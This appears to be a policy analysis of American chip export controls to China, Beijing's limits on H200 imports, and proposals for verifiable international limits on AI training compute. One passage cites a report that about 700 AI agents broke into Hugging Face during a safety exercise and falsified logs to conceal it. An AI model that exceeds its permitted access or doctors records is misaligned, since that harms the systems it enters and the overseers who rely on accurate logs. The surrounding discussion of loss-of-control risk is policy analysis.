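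On 17 October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the controls with two rules, one on chips and one on manufacturing equipment. The chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), set limits that Nvidia could no longer meet just by slowing the connections between its chips. It also covered chips sent to other countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China. But as the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, BIS did not expressly say whether the rule covered renting out a chip's computing power. Data centres in Southeast Asia bought large numbers of chips and rented them to Chinese customers.

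In December 2024 BIS extended its controls further up the supply chain. It restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), added controls on chipmaking equipment and put 140 more organisations on the Entity List, the American trade blacklist. It also created two foreign direct product rules, which apply American controls to goods made abroad with American technology. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, the aims were to delay China's development of advanced AI and to impair its chip industry. BIS had described the purpose of earlier rules mainly in terms of military advantage.

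BIS added two more rules in January 2025. One required foundries to check their customers more carefully, after TSMC made dies that ended up in Huawei's chips. Foundries had to presume that an advanced logic chip was a restricted AI chip unless they could show otherwise. The Committee objects that a Chinese designer could still overcome the presumption with a chip that has fewer than 30 billion transistors, or one that has no HBM and stays under a separate transistor limit. The other rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it.

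In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened one control by agreeing to consider licences for H200 sales to China. In guidance that May, BIS (2026) told exporters that they still needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in any country.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS released its rule on rented computing power on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. As an interim final rule, it applies while BIS collects comments. It covers companies whose headquarters or parent company is in Macau or any country under an American arms embargo, including China.

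A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre will provide these companies with a "significant" volume of computing power. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an H100:

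989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

At 35% utilisation, 760 H100s would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, less than a quarter of the European Union's 10^25 threshold. Reaching that threshold would take more than 14 months. The limit is therefore low enough to catch almost any attempt to rent a cluster for a frontier training run.

A customer might try to avoid the rule by renting small amounts of compute in many places. BIS therefore adds together data centres that share work "as a unified whole", which would probably cover a training run spread over several sites. Customers who coordinate rentals under different names are harder to catch. Tang and Tran point out that detecting them may require cloud companies to compare accounts and behaviour, which would expose many innocent users to monitoring.

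The rule creates several duties for data centres and their suppliers:

- A data centre that already rents more than the threshold to Chinese companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions.
- An operator that starts such rentals later needs a licence even if it imported the chips lawfully for another purpose.
- Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers have Chinese owners. If the operator can't or won't answer, the supplier must resolve that warning sign before shipping.
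- The control also covers indirect access. As Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes, a company can't avoid it by renting the chips itself and training a model for a Chinese customer.

BIS will judge applications case by case, so it has not banned these rentals outright. It exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops and social networks.

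A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, whatever their use. BIS says the risk of buyers diverting chips elsewhere is higher than normal in these countries. This requirement doesn't apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the supplier meets reporting requirements. The exemption covers only the country licences, so an American company that rents a large volume of computing power to Chinese customers from a data centre in Malaysia still falls under the rental control.

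The legal basis for the rental control is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously told companies that providing computing power was not an export. BIS had also supported a bill that would give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not enacted it. Yet BIS now says that some of these rentals already needed a licence, for example when a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. The Select Committee's report, by contrast, had described restrictions on cloud access as "non-existent".

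### Bills that would go further

Three of the Committee's preferred bills are close to becoming law. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach them to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Both chambers still had to vote on the package. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes how the AI OVERWATCH Act would work as introduced and also covers the Remote Access Security Act.

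| Bill | Main change | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Commerce would notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip licences for China, and Congress could block them | Agreed for the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Commerce would require exported AI chips to have security mechanisms that help detect diversion | Agreed for the defence bill |
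| MATCH Act | Controls on key chipmaking tools would cover all of China, and Washington would press allies to match them | Agreed for the defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Commerce would gain explicit authority over remote access to controlled chips | Passed the House but not among the three |

Under the AI OVERWATCH Act, Congress would need a joint resolution to block a licence. The president can veto a joint resolution, so opponents of a sale he supports would usually need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him. The bill would give Congress more warning and influence, but the president would keep most of the power.

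The Remote Access Security Act would address the doubts about BIS's authority. The November rule covers chips in foreign data centres, but chips that stay in the United States are never exported. Tang and Tran say the bill could also give BIS a clearer basis for restricting foreign customers' use of chips in American data centres.

The Committee also supports the SCALE Act, which would limit chip sales according to how much China can make itself. Supporters want to stop American companies from filling a shortage that Chinese factories can't.

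### Controls on equipment and memory

Controls on finished chips do not apply to training runs on chips that China makes itself. Supporters of denying China advanced chips therefore also want to restrict the equipment and memory that Chinese chipmakers need.

SMIC has no EUV machines, so it passes each wafer through DUV machines repeatedly, which means it needs more DUV machines for the same output. Restricting DUV machines as well would limit how many new production lines China could add.

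Many of these controls apply only to particular factories, which the Committee says allowed other Chinese chipmakers to stockpile equipment. China's share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024, when Chinese spending on foreign chipmaking equipment reached $38 billion. The Committee also cites reports that Huali Microelectronics is preparing a 7 nm production line in Shanghai. The factory is not on the Entity List, so Huali may have all the machines it needs by the time governments agree to restrict it.

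Checking where machines go is difficult because American inspectors need China's permission to visit. Arranging a visit can take weeks or months, and Chinese security officers escort the inspectors. Under the countrywide controls in the MATCH Act, officials would no longer have to work out which Chinese factory would use a machine before blocking its sale.

The bill also targets maintenance. Lithography machines need spare parts, software updates and specialist engineers, so a ban on servicing could reduce the output of machines already in China. But the Committee cites a December 2025 *Financial Times* report that Chinese factories were upgrading older ASML machines with second-hand parts and help from outside engineers, well enough to keep making 7 nm chips.

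Countrywide controls will work only if the other countries that make the equipment cooperate. ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron would lose sales. Eastland reports that ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026. The MATCH Act would have the US government seek agreement with allies first, then close any remaining gaps itself, for example by claiming authority over foreign machines that contain enough American parts.

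Restricting memory is another way to limit Chinese production. The 2024 HBM controls have made CXMT's output more important to Huawei. But the Committee notes that CXMT is not on the Entity List, and that Qualcomm, Dell and HP have begun qualifying it as a supplier during the worldwide memory shortage. Their orders would help CXMT expand while Washington tries to limit China's supply of HBM.

Equipment controls work slowly because they mainly affect factories that China has yet to equip. They can't remove the chips Huawei has already made, and SMIC can keep producing with the machines it has. Over several years, tighter controls could leave Beijing with fewer chips, so a centralised training run would take a larger share of them away from other users.

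## The case for selling American chips to China, and Beijing's case for refusing them

Sales of American AI chips to China need Beijing's approval as well as Washington's. In January 2026 the Commerce Department made it possible to export Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip from the generation before Blackwell. By November about 600,000 H200s were reportedly in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let most of them into the mainland. The Americans who favoured these sales and the Chinese officials who limited them had much the same reason: both expected developers to stay with the chips they already use.

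### The argument for sales

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, made the fullest case for sales in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that Nvidia's most important asset is the community of developers who write software for its chips, and that half of the world's AI developers are in China. Developers who switch chips have to rework their software, and most would rather not, which is why older processor families such as x86 and ARM have kept their users for so long.

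Chinese companies also publish many of the leading open models, which anyone can download and run. Models built on Nvidia chips will tend to run best on them, giving users in India, Africa and the Middle East a reason to buy American hardware. If developers build the models on Huawei chips instead, Huawei gets that advantage. Huang fears a repeat of what happened with 5G mobile networks. In CSIS's *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), the transcript of an event at a Washington think tank, he said Huawei had China's billion phone users to itself, grew large by serving them, and then exported its equipment to much of the developing world.

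Sales would also give Nvidia money for research. They might draw customers away from Huawei, leaving it with fewer fault reports and less practical experience to learn from. And they would preserve American leverage, since Washington can only threaten to withhold chips that China would otherwise buy.

The Trump administration adopted a limited version of this argument. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The administration also said that sales would discourage Huawei and other Chinese companies from redoubling their efforts to catch up. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, called that idea a "fantasy", according to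 BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*.

### Patel's objections

Patel argued that any additional compute helps a Chinese developer train a better model or run more copies of it. His example was Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. Anthropic held back the model's public release and let American companies use it first to fix their systems. According to Patel, the American lead in compute gave them time to do this, and every chip Nvidia sells to China shortens that lead.

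Huang answered that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of compute, and that China already has that much. He said Chinese companies can make up for weaker chips by linking more of them, because China has abundant electricity and empty data centres. Patel then asked how Nvidia's chips could be good enough to win the Chinese market but give China nothing it couldn't get anyway. Huang replied that buyers will take Huawei's chips if they have no better choice, and that Nvidia's are better mainly because they are easier to program.

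That reply doesn't fully remove the difficulty, because a chip that is easier to program usually delivers more of its peak speed, so the buyer still gets more useful compute. Huang's stronger point was that the United States should weigh this extra compute against the loss of the world's second-largest technology market. Which matters more depends on whether sales would keep Chinese developers on American chips.

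Patel doubted they would. China bought Teslas and iPhones in large numbers and still built its own electric cars and smartphones. Anthropic runs its models on Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's. Huang said moving a model between chips takes a lot of work, and that it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei first.

DeepSeek came close to doing so the same month. It optimised its V4 model for Huawei's Ascend chips and gave Huawei, but not Nvidia or AMD, early access to it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Alibaba and Tencent offered V4 through their cloud services within hours of its release, and Huawei's orders grew. This fits Huang's prediction that developers who lose access to Nvidia will build for its rival. But DeepSeek published V4 in standard formats that also work with Nvidia's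 software, so users abroad don't have to buy Ascend chips to run it. One model isn't enough to show whether Huang's warning about exports will come true.

### From the H20 to the H200

The H20 was a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China to stay within the American limits. It did arithmetic slowly but had fast memory, which made it useful for running models. According to Dyos (2025), in *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*, the Trump administration began requiring a licence to sell it in April 2025, and Nvidia wrote down its inventory by $5.5 billion. The administration reversed course in July.

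The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) objected to renewed H20 sales in a July letter. It argued that a ban would not simply move Nvidia's orders to Chinese companies, because they couldn't produce chips on Nvidia's scale. It cited Kessler's estimate that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips that year.

After Washington reopened the market, Chinese regulators in August steered state-backed organisations and infrastructure projects away from the H20, and many buyers cancelled their contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. In October, Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero (Ma, 2025). At the CSIS event in December, he joked that Nvidia might be the first company in history "banned on both sides".

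On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that he would allow sales to China of the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20, and of AMD's comparable MI325X. In return, the American government would receive a 25% fee, according to the law-firm analysis on JD Supra. Trump also said that China's president, Xi Jinping, had responded positively, according to MeriTalk.

White House officials had reportedly concluded that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72. If it did, withholding an older Nvidia chip would protect very little. The House Select Committee on the CCP disputed this reasoning in a letter four days after the announcement. Huawei's system uses far more chips and draws nearly four times as much power as Nvidia's. Equal performance is also little indication of how many systems Huawei can build, which largely determines how much China gains from imports.

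### The conditions on H200 sales

BIS put the policy into force on 15 January 2026 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse such licences. They would now judge each application on its merits if the exporter met several conditions:

- The chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and MI325X qualify, but Blackwell does not.
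- An exporter's total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the amount it has shipped for use in the United States.
- The sales may not delay American orders or take foundry capacity from American customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the chips' specifications, though it may test a sample from each batch.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list any remote users linked to China or several other countries, including Russia and Iran.

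The case-by-case policy covers only exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and officials would still, by default, deny a license to ship it directly from there to China. Nvidia therefore had to bring the chips to the United States first, where the laboratory could test them and the government could collect its 25% through a tariff. The tariff applies to chips with the same performance limits and, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), took effect alongside the licensing change.

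Even with the cap, Chinese companies could have bought just under a million H200s, according to an estimate that Tang and Tran cite. That is more than twice the number of comparable chips that researchers then expected Chinese factories to make in 2026. Epoch AI's later estimate for Huawei, 880,000 H100 equivalents, would make the two supplies roughly equal. Tang and Tran also doubt that Washington could enforce the conditions on use, because a Chinese buyer could move the chips after import or hide the real user behind a shell company.

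That week, Pottinger told a congressional hearing that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). But Beijing had already begun to resist the sales. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026), published the day BIS released the rule, noted that David Sacks, the White House adviser who led the policy, had said China was "rejecting" the H200.

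### Why Beijing holds back

The Chinese ministries that control imports have said little publicly about the H200, so most accounts of their reasoning come from unnamed officials and foreign analysts. The main argument for refusing the chip is that Washington can stop the supply at any time, as it did with the H20. A Chinese company that planned a data centre around the H20 in early 2025 would have lost its supply in April and had it restored in July, under the same American president.

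The second argument is that foreign chips deprive Chinese chipmakers of the large, steady orders they need to pay for new factories, and of customers who will find the faults in their software. Tang and Tran connect the import limits to "dual circulation", China's strategy of relying more on its home market, and note that deep dependence on foreign hardware and software may be expensive to undo. If Huang is right that developers rarely leave Nvidia once they start using it, Beijing has good reason to stop them from starting.

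Security is a third concern. Nvidia has developed optional software that can estimate where a chip is operating. Tom's Hardware reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, questioned whether the software amounted to a backdoor. Nvidia says it can't be used to eavesdrop or to switch a chip off, and will come first to Blackwell chips, which China can't legally buy. The January conditions raise a similar problem, since the American government would receive a Chinese buyer's list of remote users. Tang and Tran argue that each extra layer of monitoring gives China another reason to prefer its own chips.

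Beijing still objects when Washington restricts sales. After the American rule of November 2026 on rented computing power, China's Ministry of Commerce promised countermeasures to "firmly safeguard national sovereignty, security, and development interests", according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). This is consistent with refusing American chips, because Beijing wants to decide for itself how many of them China uses and for how long.

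### How Beijing steers purchases

Beijing's mildest instrument is guidance. Regulators tell companies what they would like them to buy without publishing a formal ban, as they did with the H20. They have also reportedly warned companies against buying foreign chips unless strictly necessary. State-backed bodies are least able to ignore this guidance, so publicly funded computing centres can give Chinese chipmakers a protected group of customers even while private companies prefer Nvidia.

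Import approval gives officials firmer control. After Trump's announcement, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology met Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many H200s each company wanted and what for. Under one proposal, companies would have to buy a set quantity of Chinese chips with every purchase of H200s. Tang and Tran mention reports of a 70:30 ratio. If the 70 refers to Chinese chips, a company that wanted 30,000 H200s would also have to buy 70,000 Chinese chips.

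Officials can also divide the market by use. In July 2026 they reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should favour Chinese chips for inference. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* says the approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. This division matches the strengths of Chinese hardware. Huawei's 950PR was already selling well for inference, while the 950DT, the version better suited to training, was not due until late in the year.

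Subsidies make the Chinese alternative cheaper. John Hamre, who hosted the CSIS event, said that China halves energy costs for chip companies, and Huang agreed, though neither gave a source. Cheap power is particularly useful to China's chip industry because its chips need more power to do the same work.

### The chips in Hong Kong

In December 2025 Nvidia hoped to deliver 40,000 to 80,000 H200s to China from existing stock by mid-February (Business Standard, *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February*, 2025). It had sold none by 24 February, an American export enforcement official told Congress (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). Buyers couldn't comply with both governments, because Washington required Chinese customers to use the chips only inside China, while Beijing told its technology companies to use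 Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations.

Kessler told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" of the chips, according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), although Legis1 reports that his bureau had approved licences worth roughly $10 billion. FDD, a think tank that opposes the sales, reports in *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026) that Kessler left open the possibility of authorising more.

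Reuters then reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, and that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, so the Hong Kong stockpile has about two-thirds of the computing power of Huawei's expected output for 2026.

The 600,000 figure comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales or the value of approved licences. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In December 2025 it had reportedly set a price of about $27,000 per H200. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy at most 89,000 chips, and 600,000 would cost more than $16 billion, well above the value of the licences BIS had approved by July. BIS may have approved more since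 then, and Nvidia may not have counted the waiting chips as sold. Even so, the size of the stockpile is less certain than the fact that Beijing was holding chips back.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that Huang, the loudest advocate of exports, had left the company the week before, and that Nvidia announced a new board committee on national security and export controls the same day. His departure may have made the halt easier, but Nvidia already had little reason to add to the chips in Hong Kong. It also had little revenue at stake, since licensed sales to China made up only about 2% of its data-centre revenue for the quarter, which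 Financial Express (2026) puts at $107.6 billion.

### Scarcity, price or distrust

Beijing's import policy may not fully explain the H200's slow start in China. The chip was scarce at first because Nvidia had moved production to newer chips. ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*, a Russian report based on Reuters, says that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s when Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. But scarcity doesn't explain why hundreds of thousands of finished chips were waiting at the border.

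Price is an even weaker explanation. A module of eight H200s was due to cost about 1.5 million yuan, only a quarter more than a module of the much slower H20s and about 15% less than the grey-market price. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip server, about three times the price a year earlier. Chinese companies evidently wanted more H200s than they could get.

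Distrust of American policy explains more, but not everything. If officials mainly feared losing their supply of American chips, they would be most cautious about training, where an interruption could do the most damage. Instead they allowed some H200s for training and protected the market for inference. That looks more like an industrial policy of importing what Chinese companies can't yet make well and reserving the rest for them. Tang and Tran describe the permitted imports as a stopgap while China expands its own production. They also suggest that Beijing may be using its approvals to bargain with Washington, which the public evidence can't rule out.

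### Market shares and dependence

Estimates of Nvidia's share of the Chinese market vary with their dates and definitions. Huang said that it had fallen to 50% by May 2025 and to zero by October. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China* reports that he repeated the zero figure in spring 2026 and added that American policy had "already largely backfired". Analysts at Bernstein put the share at 66% in 2024 and expected it to fall to about 8% in the coming years. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026.

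"Zero" was never quite accurate for the whole market, and it may soon be badly wrong. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules. At list price, the orders were worth more than $35 billion, almost three times Huawei's expected AI chip revenue for the year. Kress's announcement doesn't apply to these cards, because it covered only licensed Hopper products. These are orders rather than deliveries, and Beijing could still limit them, but they show how much Chinese companies would buy from Nvidia if both governments let them.

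This supports Huang's claim that Chinese developers prefer Nvidia, but too few H200s entered China to test whether sales would have kept them using its chips. The episode does show that American permission to sell chips can't create dependence by itself, because the buyer's government can admit enough to relieve a shortage and stop well before its companies come to rely on them.

The claim that sales would take revenue from Huawei is also weak for now. Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand, so an imported H200 would mostly add to China's compute rather than replace an Ascend. The same shortage weakens Beijing's case, because keeping out H200s doesn't increase Huawei's sales this year if it can already sell everything it makes. The benefit has to come later, from investors who trust that future factories will have customers and from developers who learn to use Chinese software. Meanwhile,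 refusing the chips hurts Chinese AI companies. Zhang Yuchun, a manager at the Chinese cloud company SuperCloud, said in December 2025 that training the country's leading models still relied on Nvidia cards.

A chip that has reached China also gives Washington little leverage, since its owner can keep using it after sales stop, whereas a supplier can cut off access to rented chips. Beijing told companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations, which reduced dependence at home but left those companies exposed to a cutoff abroad. When the November rule restricted such rentals, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express.

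## The case for limits that both countries accept and can check

American export controls and Chinese import limits are unilateral. Each government decides which chips may cross its border, and neither promises the other anything about the models it trains. Supporters of agreed limits argue that some dangers of advanced AI would affect both countries no matter who built it, and that American controls can't stop a training run on chips that China makes itself.

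### Why a lead may not be enough

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the risk of losing control of AI, has drafted the most detailed agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody knows how to control an AI that outperforms people at every cognitive task. Developers cannot set a model's goals by editing its weights, or find out what its goals are by reading them. If such an AI turned against people, it would matter little which country had trained it.

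On this view, a lead helps only if the leader has time to make its models safe. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody else did, a developer elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want the two governments to bring in every other country that could build comparable AI systems.

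The argument for cooperation rests partly on risks from AI short of superintelligence. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a report that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Even with an American lead in AI, runaway agents from one country could shut down a hospital in the other and start a crisis that neither government wanted.

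China's own chip output, which export controls on finished chips don't cover, is still small compared with Nvidia's. As it grows, a larger number of dangerous training runs will become possible without American chips, but an agreement could cover runs on either country's hardware. Scher and colleagues add that delay makes checking harder, because chips spread to more places and governments may start building secret data centres.

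How persuasive the case for limits is depends mainly on how likely a catastrophe seems. Scher and colleagues cite a survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The fear is common among researchers, but that doesn't make it correct. Someone who expects advanced AI to remain controllable has much more reason to prefer a lead to agreed limits.

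### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft sets different rules for three sizes of training run:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers could train freely.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they would have to submit their code and data for review and use only approved techniques. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, the agreement would ban training, with possible exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

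The upper limit on training compute is a tenth of the European Union's threshold, above which developers only face extra duties. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was still near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the agreement would forbid anyone from training another model with that much compute. Companies could keep running the models they already had, but could use no more than 10^23 FLOP to train them further.

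To enforce these limits, each country would have 120 days to declare every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and put it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about two years to reach the 10^24 limit. The American rule of November 2026 on rented computing power has a much higher threshold, about 760 H100s. Even a single 64-chip rack of Huawei's Atlas 950 would have to be declared, because it equals about 32 H100s, twice MIRI's threshold. Owners could keep their chips but would have to switch off any that inspectors couldn't monitor adequately.

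Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. China would have to open the plants that make Huawei's logic dies and memory to foreign monitoring, or stop making AI chips there. In return, the agreement would presume approval for chip sales between members, so China could expect to buy American chips that export controls now block. Washington and Beijing would both have to consent to sales of chipmaking equipment, which means the United States could keep EUV machines out of China.

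The draft also restricts research, because more efficient training would soon make any fixed cap too high. Scher and colleagues would limit work on training methods, better AI chips and better ways to manufacture them. American and Chinese officials could check compliance by interviewing researchers in each other's countries.

The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that acts only by consensus. Taiwan, home of TSMC, is an awkward case because Beijing does not accept it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying a nuclear arrangement under which Taiwan accepts international inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They expect the restrictions to last for decades if necessary and concede that neither government is yet willing to accept them.

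### Belfield's agency and chip pact

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes regulating large training runs rather than banning those above a fixed size. National regulators would assess each run beforehand and might eventually have the power to refuse it. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would set common safeguards and monitor whether countries followed them.

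A "Secure Chips Agreement" would give the agency leverage by barring countries without a certified system of regulation from importing advanced chips. Members would start by giving each chip a unique identity in a registry, then add random audits and eventually on-chip mechanisms. Belfield also proposes a joint American and allied project to train the most advanced models, and leaves agreements with adversaries to its last phase.

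The bargain would have China accept outside scrutiny in exchange for chips. This offer was stronger in 2024 than it is now. Beijing has since limited imports of American chips, and it has little reason to join a system whose enforcement relies on a dependence that Beijing wants to end. The offer still has some value because Chinese companies want more Nvidia chips than they can get.

Belfield's comparison with nuclear trade shows how much the plan relies on a concentrated supply chain. Each item that the main nuclear export group controls has six to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips had only one to three. China is now adding manufacturers at those steps, and other members couldn't make these new manufacturers refuse a Chinese customer.

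### Narrower agreements

States could also agree on much less. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, compares several kinds of agreement by how well governments could check them. It assumes that checking will be difficult, partly because developers will learn to spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.

| Example of an agreement | Could states verify it today? | After five years of serious work? |
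|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

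Sharing has "political limits" because a state that gives away knowledge or chips must accept the risk of misuse. Pooling is easier because a joint institution can show its members how it uses what they contribute.

Harack and colleagues' conclusion about data centres seems to contradict Scher and colleagues, who believe their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient today. The difference is partly that Scher and colleagues would put inspectors beside the chips and switch off whatever they couldn't check, while Harack and colleagues look for methods that governments could accept even in military and intelligence data centres.

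The three proposals also make different assumptions about who controls the supply of chips:

| | What it limits | Who is bound | Does it assume control of the chip supply chain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training compute, undeclared clusters, chip production and some research | The United States and China first, then as many countries as possible | Members must monitor every AI chip factory, but no single country has to control them all |
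| Belfield | Large training runs that regulators haven't approved | Members of the agency, while non-members lose chip imports | Yes, because exporters must be able to withhold chips |
| Harack and colleagues, on data-centre rules | Whichever computations the parties agree to restrict | The states that sign | No, but inspectors need access to data centres and new verification hardware |

### American and Chinese diplomacy in 2026

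The two governments have so far agreed to talk and to warn each other. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

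Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The next round of talks was still due on 17 November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need to make their own AI companies report serious incidents.

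Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced its restrictions on rented computing power. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

The Chinese account was more general. Xi called on the two countries to work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. It adds that Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024 to keep decisions about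 nuclear weapons in human hands. The understanding Bessent described is broader than that agreement, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

The texts the two governments published after these meetings do not limit compute, require either country to declare its chips or data centres, or give either country a right to inspect the other's.

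Trump's position leaves room for some cooperation. He told reporters after Shenzhen that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", and told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). But he has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which would be hard to reconcile with an international body that had power over American training runs. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. The two leaders may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December, which Trump says Xi will attend, according to aif.ru's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

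### Objections in Washington and Beijing

Each government would suspect the other of cheating. Scher and colleagues expect this and propose that both countries run their own intelligence operations, alongside continuous monitoring of declared sites, and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Finding a hidden cluster is partly a technical problem, but the draft agreement also has a political weakness. Inspecting a suspected site requires the executive council's consensus. On a council of only two members, the accused government could block both the inspection and any finding that it had violated the agreement.

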